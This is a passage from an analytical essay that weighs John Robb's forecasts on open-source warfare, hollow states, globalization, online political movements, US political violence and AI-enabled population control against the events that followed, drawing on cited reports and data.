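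Germany has had a worse year. An arson attack in Berlin on January 3, 2026 cut power to 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses, some of them for four days. A radical-left group claimed responsibility (Wehrmann, *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks*, 2026). In September, sabotage at two sites briefly shut down coal-fired generating units, including 4.2 gigawatts of capacity in the west, and police detained a 48-year-old man on suspicion of further attacks. The engineer Martin Braun told The Insider (*Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany*, 2026) that saboteurs could plausibly cause long regional outages. He thought a nationwide blackout would be much harder to cause, because European grids have backup routes, reserves and automatic protection.

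The Western case that best supports Robb's forecasts was a cyberattack. In May 2021 a small criminal group broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company shut the line for several days. Panicked drivers emptied filling stations. The attack caused losses far larger than what it cost the group, much as Robb had described.

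Robb's forecast for the West has been partly right. Small groups do attack infrastructure there, and more often in the last few years than in the 2010s. But no deliberate attack on a Western grid has caused a blackout nearly as large as the one in 2003, and the evidence doesn't show the rising success rate he predicted.

### Gangs and germs

The essay's forecast about gangs was more accurate. In 2006 a prison gang called the PCC had paralyzed São Paulo for days, and Robb expected gangs elsewhere to challenge city governments in the same way. In 2019 gunmen from the Sinaloa cartel took over the Mexican city of Culiacán until the government released their leader's son, and by 2025 gangs held most of Haiti's capital. The forecast was right about the developing world, but the American gang MS-13, which he thought might one day hold a city hostage, has not done so. The clash in São Paulo did not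 keep escalating either. The PCC grew into an international drug business while the city's murder rate fell.

Robb was wrong about biological weapons. He wrote that biotechnology would make it possible to develop them widely "in less than a decade", and that repeated attempts to use new strains of viruses or bacteria were almost certain. Nearly two decades later, no terrorist group is known to have released an engineered germ.

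### Drones in Ukraine and Iran

Robb's newest examples of successful disruption are countries. In his July 2026 newsletter post *Drone Hedgehogs*, he argued that Ukraine and Iran had used cheap drones to fight much larger powers to a standstill. In military language, a hedgehog is a group of scattered strongholds that support one another and are hard to bypass. Robb applies the word to a whole country that disperses its forces, builds drones in huge numbers and hits oil facilities and shipping far beyond its borders until the stronger side wants to stop.

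Independent evidence supports some of this. Robb says that drones have slowed Russian offensives to between 50 and 90 meters a day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives had been gaining 15 to 70 meters a day. Ukrainian strikes on refineries also helped push Russia to restrict gasoline exports in 2025. His claim that drones have killed hundreds of thousands of Russian soldiers is at the limit of what is plausible, since the institute put Russian deaths from all causes at no more than 325,000 by the end of 2025. The standstill also falls short of a Ukrainian victory, since Russia still occupies about a fifth of the country.

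The claims about Iran are weaker. Basu and Demarest (2026) reported in *How drones have changed the nature of war*, published by Axios in March, that drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 each had let Iran do far more damage to American forces than an isolated country otherwise could. Robb went further, writing that Iran had "undisputed control" of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most Gulf oil. A month later, in *The Great Powers Respond* (2026), he called the conflict a stalemate, which suggests that control was still in dispute. He also wrote of "ballistic drones", apparently meaning missiles, and so credited cheap new technology with damage that an older, more expensive one may have done.

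The method is nonetheless the systems disruption that Robb described in Iraq. He had expected guerrillas to use it, but by August 2026 he was defining a drone hedgehog as "a country with a large drone-fueled arsenal". By his figures, Ukraine makes about seven million drones a year and Iran around 100,000, with components from China. Guerrillas can't match that output. Countries also have refineries and power stations that an enemy can bomb, and he once thought that the lack of such targets gave small groups a decisive advantage.

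The mismatch is worse in the 2007 essay, where Robb wrote that wars between states were "receding into the past" and were viable only against disconnected or powerless countries. That forecast is a miss, because Russia invaded Ukraine, which was neither disconnected nor powerless. His broader forecast about cheap disruption is a partial hit, because he was right about the method but mostly wrong about who would use it best.

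The Houthis are the strongest evidence for Robb's view. From late 2023 their attacks drove much of the world's container traffic away from the Red Sea and around Africa. But they run a government and get weapons from Iran, so they are very different from the small, independent groups he had in mind. Smaller groups may yet become as capable. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*, Peterson's paper for the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center, reports that methods from Ukraine have already appeared in Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico.

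### Armored suburbs and self-reliant cities

Robb's *Power to the People*, a 2006 article for the business magazine Fast Company, described how Americans would respond to a new wave of terrorism. The rich and the multinationals would leave the public security system first, hiring military companies such as Blackwater and Triple Canopy and flying between safe places on shared private jets. The middle class would follow by forming "armored suburbs" with their own generators, communications and police auxiliaries. The poor would be left in closely watched cities with few services. From 2016 on, those cities would recover by becoming self-reliant. Reason's *Arming the Burbclaves* reprinted the opening of the scenario. A reader of Zenpundit's *Devolution and Decentralization* thought the scenario read like a parody of *Snow Crash*, a science-fiction novel about a privatized America.

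The wave of attacks that Robb expected to trigger these changes never came, and most of the changes didn't happen either. His forecast about the rich was partly right. They do buy protection, and many American companies spent more on it after a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. But private guards have supplemented the police rather than replaced them, and they outnumbered American police officers well before 2006. Private jets have also multiplied, but they still rely on public air traffic control. The private security market changed most in foreign wars. Blackwater's successor merged with Triple Canopy in 2014, and an article from NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, called firms like Blackwater "quaint" compared with Russia's Wagner Group.

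Robb's forecast of armored suburbs was wrong. Many Americans live in gated communities, as they did in 2006, and many own generators, but suburbs have not set up corporate-trained police auxiliaries or left the grid. Robb also misjudged where the poor would live, since by the 2010s more poor Americans lived in suburbs than in cities. He was right that cameras would spread, though rich districts have them too.

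Robb did better on technology. He expected software that would combine maps, the position of emergency crews and reports from residents, and such systems are now common. He was right, though this was easy to predict a year after Google Maps appeared. He was partly right about solar power on buildings. Panels have spread widely, but the writer David Brin pointed out in *An Interview with David Brin on Resiliency* (Denning, 2019) that almost all American solar roofs had a switch that shut them down when the grid failed. Home batteries have since begun to change this, but most solar homes still depend on the grid.

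Robb's clearest miss was on emergency communications. He wrote that "corporate communications monopolies will crumble" as cities built their own emergency wireless networks. Instead, Congress created FirstNet, a single national network for emergency services, in 2012, and the government hired AT&T to build and run it. A few places tried something closer to his idea. Next City's *Yesterday's Internet Isn't Good Enough for Tomorrow's Cities* (2016) describes how a small community wireless network in Red Hook, Brooklyn, kept working and helped residents reach aid when the neighborhood lost power and then its phones during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But Brin said that none of the many efforts to build such networks had attracted more than a tiny number of users.

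Robb used the term "resilient community" for a place that could look after itself. By 2008 he was presenting such communities as the answer to state failure, but few people have needed them for that purpose. Existing efforts to build them mostly prepare for storms and fires, and governments fund many of these efforts.

### From bankrupt states to disloyal ones

In September 2008, as the financial crisis peaked, Robb predicted "an acceleration in the decline of the state". He expected governments in financial distress to sell their assets cheaply and hand their services to companies until everything was "fee-based". Guerrilla groups and corporations would then fight over what remained. *John Robb's failed state hypothesis*, a post on the P2P Foundation's blog about peer-to-peer cooperation, reproduced the forecast but disagreed with it. The post predicted "a rebirth of the nation-state and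 its regulatory policies" and argued that Robb ignored the power of mass movements to change what governments do.

The counter-forecast was much more accurate. The US government took control of the insurer AIG that same month, the British government soon owned most of the Royal Bank of Scotland, and both tightened bank regulation. During the pandemic, states closed whole economies and paid people's wages. US federal spending grew from about 19 percent of national output in 2007 to about 23 percent in 2024. The forecast of "privatization of everything" was wrong. The forecast that the state would decline was partly right at most, in countries such as Greece, which lost access to credit in 2010 and had to sell public assets in return for loans.

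Robb has since redefined the hollow state. In 2009 he still meant a shell without legitimacy, services or control. Much of that is observable, such as whether schools open, taxes come in and police control the streets. In *Hollow State End Game*, a post from June 2026, he wrote that countries become hollow when they give up nationalism. In his account, citizens then shift their loyalty to rival groups that form online, decisions become incoherent, and the state finally turns to tyranny to keep control. He now counts most of the world's countries as hollow and names China as an exception.

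This makes the idea much harder to test. A government that delivered services and kept order was not hollow under the old definition but may be under the new one, and Robb gives no measure of how much nationalism a country needs. The theory fits both a weak government that loses control and a strong one that tightens it. He also has not settled on a cause. He blamed financial distress in 2008, the concentrated wealth of disloyal elites in a May 2026 piece about ancient Rome, and the loss of nationalism three weeks after that. In June he wrote that tyranny was the only course open to a hollow state, but later that month he wrote that hollow states were "starting to act like nations again".

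Britain was his main example of the final stage. He claimed that assaults by immigrants soared as immigration "grew without constraint", and that the government suppressed the news to protect its legitimacy. Official figures contradict the claim of unconstrained growth. Net migration peaked at about 944,000 in the year to March 2023 and, after the government tightened visa rules, fell to about 204,000 in the year to June 2025. He also put "non-assimilating immigration" at 19 percent, but official statistics have no such category. The closest figure is the share of residents born abroad, which was 16.8 percent in England and Wales in 2021 and includes people who have lived there for decades.

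The claim about assaults is difficult to check, because the main crime statistics do not record whether an offender is an immigrant. Foreign citizens make up about 12 percent of prisoners in England and Wales, close to their share of the adult population. He is partly right about suppression. In 2025 Louise Casey's official review of child sexual exploitation by groups found that the authorities had not recorded the ethnicity of two-thirds of the perpetrators, and that some organizations had avoided the subject for fear of seeming racist. But the government's actions are inconsistent with a state effort to hide the subject. It commissioned and published the review and ordered a national inquiry, and new guidance then encouraged the police to release the nationality and ethnicity of suspects in serious cases.

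### Who is ending globalization

The subtitle of *Brave New War* includes "the End of Globalization", and in June 2026 Robb wrote that globalization was "in widespread retreat across the West". Globalization has stopped deepening, but it hasn't ended. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency, estimated that world trade grew by about 7 percent in 2025 and passed $35 trillion for the first time. It also estimated that foreign direct investment rose to about $1.6 trillion, though much of the increase passed through financial centers. Relative to the size of the world economy, trade has been roughly flat since 2008.

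The retreat from globalization is clearer in government policy. The average American tariff rose from about 2.5 percent at the start of 2025 to around 17 percent by the autumn, the highest since the 1930s. The Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs in February 2026, and the administration replaced some of them under other laws. Many Western governments have also restricted immigration and exports of advanced technology.

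Governments chose these measures, mostly because of lost factory jobs, shortages during the pandemic and rivalry with China. In 2007 Robb had expected small groups to exploit global networks while states grew too weak to stop them. The disruption of Red Sea shipping comes closest to his forecast, but it made trade slower and more expensive without stopping it. He might answer that voters who organized online pushed their governments into protectionism, but that is a different mechanism from sabotage. His forecast that globalization would end was partly right about the direction of change but wrong about its cause. That error also counts against his theory of hollow states, since a government needs a good deal of control over its own borders to close them. Barnett's argument that states make the rules explains the tariffs better.

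## Online political movements and conflict inside the United States

Robb applied his theory to protests before he applied it to elections. In *Networked Tribalism*, an October 2020 interview with Voices of VR, he described a sequence from open-source warfare in Iraq to open-source protest, then open-source politics and finally networked tribalism. He said he had first seen open-source protest in Colombia, apparently meaning the 2008 marches against the FARC guerrillas, which began with a Facebook group.

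The first three stages share the mechanism Robb had found in Iraq, a plausible promise and free copying of whatever works. In the online discussion *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient Communities* (Lebkowsky and Robb, 2011), he also explained how such movements end. Egyptians had agreed only on removing President Hosni Mubarak, and Robb wrote that a movement "dissolves" once it reaches its goal. In his account, other participants ignore or attack leaders who try to steer the movement toward a larger program.

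### The protests of 2011

The night before Egypt's protests began, Robb loosely forecast more revolts like Tunisia's. In September 2011 he told Lebkowsky that the uprisings had "played out as anticipated" and that most of those in Tunisia, Egypt, Syria and Libya would probably succeed. The rulers of Tunisia and Egypt had already lost power and Libyan rebels held Tripoli, so only Syria's outcome was still really uncertain. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power in Syria until an armed offensive drove him out in December 2024. Robb nonetheless wrote in November 2016 that open-source protest had toppled the governments of all four countries.

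Egypt fits Robb's account of how movements end. The coalition broke up after Mubarak resigned, the Muslim Brotherhood won the elections, and the army took power in 2013. Egypt fits the idea of a leaderless revolt less well. *Overcoming collective action problems in Egypt* (Farrell, 2011) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a core of planners had decided in early January to repeat what the Tunisians had done. Robb's model allows for leaders who advance the shared goal, so the planners don't refute it, but somebody had to prepare the first success before others could copy it.

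Occupy Wall Street began in New York on 17 September 2011. In *Occupy Wall Street (the theory)*, whose earliest dated copy is from 3 October, Robb (2011) advised the protesters to admit anyone who disliked Wall Street and to ignore people with a more complex agenda. He predicted more open-source protests, which he thought were likely to become "a prominent feature of the geopolitical landscape". He was right, though this was easy to predict after the Arab uprisings. Mass protests spread through Brazil and Turkey in 2013 and Hong Kong, Chile and Lebanon in 2019. He also wondered whether such a protest could bring down a giant bank or an American president within five years. None did, but he had not predicted that one would.

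The protests became more common but not more effective. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65 percent in the 1990s. She partly blamed movements' reliance on digital organizing and their reluctance to have leaders. Occupy faded after police cleared its camp in Zuccotti Park in November 2011. Global Guerrillas' *Beyond Zuccotti* (2011) described the camp as the movement's plausible promise, because it proved that protesters could hold ground in a major American city without immediate arrest. Losing it therefore hurt the movement badly, which is hard to reconcile with Robb's later claim that open-source movements are "impervious to most forms of repressive counter-attack".

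### Trump's 2016 campaign

That later claim comes from his post on Donald Trump's election, which Subrealism's *Did Organized Crime Just Now Do This In America?* (2016) copied on 13 November, five days after the vote. Robb wrote that an open-source insurgency had taken control of the White House. He said he had written little about it that fall because "it hit too close to home", but "I knew what would happen". No dated copy of the claim from before the election is known, so it can be treated only as an explanation, not as a forecast.

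Robb later gave more detail in *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*, an October 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show. He said hundreds of pro-Trump groups kept trying out jokes, images and lines of attack, while the Democrats ran a well-funded, centrally controlled campaign. Trump broadcast whatever caught on. Rutt, who had built software to track the pro-Trump Reddit forum The_Donald, said few of the memes started there. Users brought them from wilder sites and voted up the best, which sometimes spread to Breitbart, Fox News and Trump's Twitter account.

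Independent research supports this part of the account. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018), Savvas Zannettou and colleagues traced 160 million images across several sites and found that The_Donald was the most efficient community at spreading memes to the others. The study did not measure whether the memes affected votes.

Robb's claims about organization hold up less well. He wrote that the movement had eliminated "any need for 'ground game' or standard political organization", but the Republican Party had done that organizing. Press Uncuffed's *Let Them Eat Trump* (2018) reports that Trump fired most of his data staff after winning the nomination and relied almost solely on the party's data. According to a news report quoted by emptywheel, a national security blog, the same data were the main source for getting out the vote.

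Established media also contributed to Trump's success. The tracking firm mediaQuant estimated that by early 2016 he had received nearly $2 billion worth of free coverage, more than twice Hillary Clinton's total. In *Network Propaganda* (2018), Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts analyzed millions of news stories and gave more weight to Fox News, Breitbart and mainstream coverage of Clinton's emails than to anonymous users of fringe sites. Donors explain less of Trump's success, since Clinton heavily outspent him.

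A writer on the P2P Foundation's blog used Robb's phrase "Trump Insurgency" to argue that the 2016 election was not ordinary politics. The primaries support that view, because Trump won them against the wishes of most Republican leaders. The general election looks more ordinary, because about nine in ten Republicans voted for their party's nominee, as they usually do, and fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the result. Robb's explanation is therefore partly right, since an online movement helped Trump, an outsider, take over the Republican Party, but party loyalty then helped him win the presidency.

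### From swarms to tribes

Robb next described the opposition to Trump. His post "The Open Source Protest to Oust Trump", cited by the P2P Foundation, is dated 21 January 2017, the day of the Women's Marches. He may have expected such protests earlier, since the blog Free North Carolina copied his election post in November under the title *Trump's insurgency creates our Tahrir* (2016), though the blogger may have written that title. Organizers had announced the march in Washington soon after the election, so predicting protest took little foresight. Protesters did not oust Trump, who was voted out in 2020.

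In October 2019 Robb told The Jim Rutt Show that this "resistance" was taking over the Democratic Party and pushing aside compromise candidates such as Joe Biden. This forecast was wrong, because party politicians coordinated faster than the resistance did. Within five months Biden won the South Carolina primary and his moderate rivals withdrew and endorsed him. He went on to win the nomination and the presidency.

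He was more perceptive about the resistance's methods. Robb drew on the strategist John Boyd to distinguish the red network, which disrupts opponents by constantly changing the subject, from the blue network, which attacks them on moral grounds and tries to exclude them. In the same interview he described a campaign to make technology companies delete Trump's Twitter account. The pressure was public knowledge, since Senator Kamala Harris had called for a suspension that same October. Twitter banned Trump fifteen months later, after the attack on the Capitol.

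The aftermath of the bans weakens the claim that such networks resist suppression. NPR's *Kicked off Facebook and Twitter, far-right groups lose online clout* (2022) describes groups scrambling to find new homes online a year later. Even a network with no leader may depend on companies that can remove it from their platforms.

Robb uses "swarm" for a large number of people who act together online against a target without central direction. His best-known foreign example is the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The published summary of The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on War in Ukraine* (2022), released the next day, covers Vladimir Putin's intentions and the likely campaign but does not mention a swarm. The earliest dated evidence of the idea is a podcast episode of 10 March, also called *Open Source Warfare*. By then Western governments had frozen much of Russia's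 central bank reserves, and hundreds of companies were leaving the country. Online pressure probably made the companies leave sooner. But governments controlled the reserves and the weapons, and even Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" of hackers began with an appeal from a government minister. The online response was real, but Robb described it after it had happened and left out much of what states had done.

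By October 2020, Robb saw networked tribalism as "a bad outcome for open source politics", which he had once hoped would be beneficial. People in an open-source movement share only a goal, whereas members of a networked tribe share an identity or an enemy. In Trust Revolution, an undated podcast, he argues that viral content can create such an identity in days by making people empathize with a victim.

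The change repairs a weakness in his model. Trump's supporters reached their goal in 2016, yet their movement did not dissolve. Robb called it largely dormant in 2019, wrote in 2025 that political networks such as the red network go through "birth, death, and rebirth", and said in *Blitzing DC* that a networked organization now controlled Washington. But Robb can now explain a movement's breakup by saying it fulfilled its promise, and its survival by saying it became a tribe. Unless he specifies in advance which will happen, neither outcome can count against him. In a June 2025 post, he also credited Trump with steering the red network through a near split over war with Iran, which gives one leader a far larger role than the original theory did.

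Robb probably overstates the network's part in creating the divisions. A study by Zachary Neal, cited in the introduction to the Voices of VR interview, found that cooperation between the parties in Congress had been declining since the 1970s. Academics working with Meta changed what thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months around the 2020 election and found no measurable change in polarization. A short experiment can't measure the effects of two decades of social media, but this one gives little support to the idea that algorithms are the main cause.

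### What he expected inside the United States

In his dated statements, Robb described several kinds of domestic trouble but did not forecast a civil war. In September 2011, in a later part of the online discussion (Robb, Townsend and Lebkowsky, 2011), he wrote, "Economic depression is our future." He expected a decade of global depression, bankrupt states and perhaps a crisis of capitalism, followed by recovery through local production. This forecast was wrong, because the American economy grew from 2009 until the pandemic, its longest expansion on record. In The Freeman's *Are National Hierarchies Becoming Obsolete?* (2013), he expected people to opt out of failing governments rather than fight them, and said that governments would survive in some form "well past our lifetimes".

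After 2016 Robb wrote about conflict more often, mostly meaning conflict over information. In 2019 he described American politics as a battleground between two weaponized social networks. In October 2020 he warned that networked tribalism "could end up being very bad". In The Great Simplification, an interview apparently recorded in late 2023, he recalled Marshall McLuhan's prediction that a third world war would be a guerrilla information war in which everyone would be a combatant. He said of the infighting that "it only intensifies as we reach the endpoint". In his June 2026 account, hollow states end in tyranny. He gave no date or probability for any of this, so most of it can't be tested.

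He did discuss physical violence after it occurred. The Jim Rutt Show episode *John Robb on Protest Tactics & Reforms* covered the burning of a Minneapolis police station in 2020. Another episode, *John Robb on Jan 6th, 2021*, was released six days after the attack on the Capitol and presented the attack as a domestic open-source insurgency whose members had varied motives.

The crowd at the Capitol fits that description quite well. Nearly nine in ten of the first people charged had no known ties to a militia or similar group, and all of them could share the simple goal of stopping Congress from certifying Biden's victory. But Trump had summoned his supporters to Washington that day, and juries later convicted leaders of two organized groups, the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, of seditious conspiracy. Congress certified the result that night, and Trump returned to power four years later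 by winning an election.

### Polarization, violence and civil war

Scholars disagree about whether such events are leading to civil war. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who wrote *How Civil Wars Start*, told IGCC, a University of California research institute, in January 2022 that the United States was showing signs of greater instability and political violence. She relied on the two factors that a government task force had found to be the best predictors. One is whether a country is an anocracy, meaning neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. The other is whether its people organize politically around identities such as race or religion. She expects a modern civil war to look like a campaign of attacks by scattered militias rather than a war between armies. This forecast is Walter's, but it matches the kind of fighting Robb's theory describes.

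Walter's critics mostly accept that American politics has become more dangerous, but they question whether this will lead to war. In *Why I do not expect a civil war in America*, Blattman (2022) recalls a warning that the United States faced a financial collapse like Argentina's. The crisis that followed was severe but never approached Argentina's. He thinks about violence in the same way, and writes that insurgency or civil war is not the most likely risk: "Not even close, in my mind." Star Tribune's *Are we really facing a second civil war?* quotes Josh Kertzer, a Harvard political scientist who knows many civil war scholars and said that "very few of them" thought the country was on the brink of civil war. In a hostile review of Walter's book, UnHerd complained that people who make a living from such warnings seldom know the armed rural Americans they fear.

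The same *Star Tribune* article quotes the conflict scholar Thomas Homer-Dixon, who wrote that American democracy could collapse by 2025 and cause "widespread civil violence". He hedged with "could", but he gave a date that readers can check against events, which made his warning more specific than anything Robb offered.

Robb's forecast about polarization was partly right. In 2020 he expected tribal loyalties to keep strengthening, and Americans remain deeply divided. In a June 2025 Gallup poll, a record low of 58 percent said they were extremely or very proud to be American, including 92 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats. This somewhat supports his idea that party identity now shapes national loyalty, although pride also depends on who is president. The forecast required little foresight, since the parties had been moving apart for decades.

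Scattered violence has increased, though counts vary widely with the definition. Researchers at the University of Maryland counted about 150 politically motivated attacks in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as in the first half of 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, using a much narrower definition of terrorism, counted five left-wing attacks or plots and one right-wing attack in roughly the same period. The Capitol Police investigated nearly 15,000 threatening or worrying communications and actions against members of Congress and other people the force protects in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2024. Most such cases never lead to an attack. The worst attacks of 2025 included the killings of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June and of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September.

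Surveys are just as sensitive to wording. In a Marist poll in autumn 2025, 30 percent of Americans agreed that people might have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up from 19 percent in April 2024. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate such figures, and that support falls sharply when the question describes a specific crime. The increase is still worrying because both polls used the same wording.

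Robb made no dated forecast of these attacks that could be counted as correct. Most of the killers acted alone and targeted prominent people, which is closer to the symbolic violence he considered outdated than to the sabotage by cooperating groups that his theory suggests. His model better fits Minneapolis in January 2026, when residents, who were overwhelmingly unarmed, used messaging apps to track and film federal immigration agents. The agents shot and killed two American citizens that month, and in February the government announced that it was ending the immigration operation.

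The United States has had no organized armed conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source, defines this as fighting between organized sides, at least one of them a government, that kills at least 25 people a year. Nothing in the United States comes close to that threshold. The handover in January 2027 to the Congress elected in the November 2026 midterms is a further test. Robb did not predict a civil war, so its absence counts neither for nor against his forecasts.

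### The long night

Robb's largest pending forecast is what he calls the long night, in which a small group uses AI to watch and steer a whole population. In The Great Simplification he presented it as a danger to avoid, "the most aggressive and intrusive and controlling system" imaginable, and proposed open-source AI as a defense. Trust Revolution describes an AI assigned to every person that builds a profile, manipulates behavior and punishes dissent, and quotes Robb as saying that switching it on would take only "the political will or the political mistake". Strong evidence for the forecast would be a government or company that combined data on most people's messages, movements and payments, and automatically penalized lawful dissent in ways that courts and voters could not stop. Surveillance or targeted advertising alone would not be strong evidence. Evidence against it would include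 enforceable limits on combining such data, widespread use of AI that people control themselves, and opposition parties that keep winning elections where the technology is available. Robb gives no deadline, so continued freedom can weaken the forecast but never refute it. The show's summary also says that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 delayed the long night. Musk restored many banned accounts and loosened the platform's rules, which fits the claim, but nobody has shown that the previous owners were about to build such a system. The purchase also gave control of a major network to one man who also owns an AI company, so it may instead have hastened the long night.
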